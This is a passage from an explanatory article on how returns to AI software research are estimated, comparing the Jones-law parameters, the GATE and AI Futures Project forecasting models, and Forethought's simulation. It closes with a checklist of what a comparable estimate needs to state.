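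Economists have pooled estimates of the separate exponents. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira. One found that a larger stock of ideas makes new ideas slightly harder to find, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to doing more research at the same time. Pooling is easier to justify for λ than for β because λ does not depend on the unit of output, although it still depends on how each study measures research input.

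### The returns in forecasting models

Some forecasting models contain a parameter similar to r, but its definitions differ too. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, describes two of these models, its own and Epoch AI's GATE, in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025).

GATE splits AI research into many tasks. It calculates research input from the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI. It then converts that input into software efficiency with an equation from the same family as the Jones law, and multiplies software efficiency by training compute to calculate how capable AI becomes. A return in GATE is therefore a total-input return in units of training efficiency. It would need the same conversions as the OpenAI estimate, and it would not count as new evidence because it is an assumption of the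 model.

The AI Futures Project's model gives a central role to research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select good experiments and learn from the results. Its equation for software S is

(dS/dt)/S = S^(−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

where experiment throughput is the rate at which the company completes experiments. This is the Jones law with λ set to 1 and research effort equal to taste times throughput. The model uses a second parameter, m, for the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute (training compute times software efficiency) doubles.

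If training compute and experiment throughput stay constant, research effort grows as S^m. Progress then accelerates through better taste alone if m is larger than β, so the ratio m/β has a threshold of 1. This ratio can be compared with a labour-only return measured in research labour, because both include the effect of better software on research while experiments stay limited.

In Forethought's simulation, each doubling of research labour multiplies the pace by 2^0.3, and β is 0.25. The counterpart of m is therefore 0.3, and the ratio of m to β is 1.2. If each doubling of training efficiency brings two doublings of research labour, measuring software by training efficiency would double m to 0.6 and β to 0.5, leaving the ratio at 1.2.

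The growth rates for language models show how large m would have to be. Suppose that research effort, as the AI Futures Project defines it, grew by 1.15 logs a year, the same rate as OpenAI's mix of staff and computing power. If efficiency tripled each year, β would be about 1.05, so each doubling of effective compute would have to come with about 1.05 doublings of taste. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, β would be 0.64, and 0.64 doublings of taste would be enough.

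The AI Futures Project considers taste a more useful focus than the efficiency trends behind Forethought's estimate, because it expects better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. But taste is harder to measure than efficiency. The project bases only some of its parameters on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses, which visitors to its website can change. A value of m/β from the model could be placed on the common scale, but it would be a forecaster's assumption, like Forethought's 1.2, rather than a measurement.

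Some models have no counterpart to r. Ho and Whitfill describe a model proposed by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the existing level of software limits how much extra research can achieve at once. This model is harder to estimate than the Jones law, and its parameters are not interchangeable with λ and β.

### What an estimate needs to state

To be comparable with others, an estimate of the return to AI software research should state:

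- the equation, and the value of λ if the method assumes one;
- what it counts as research input, whose research it includes, and how fast that input grew;
- whether the input is yearly or cumulative, and over which period;
- what one doubling of the output means, and how much research labour it brings;
- whether computing power for experiments grew, what weight it has, and whether the return assumes that it stays fixed;
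- which earlier estimates it uses, and which steps are measurements, assumptions or forecasts.
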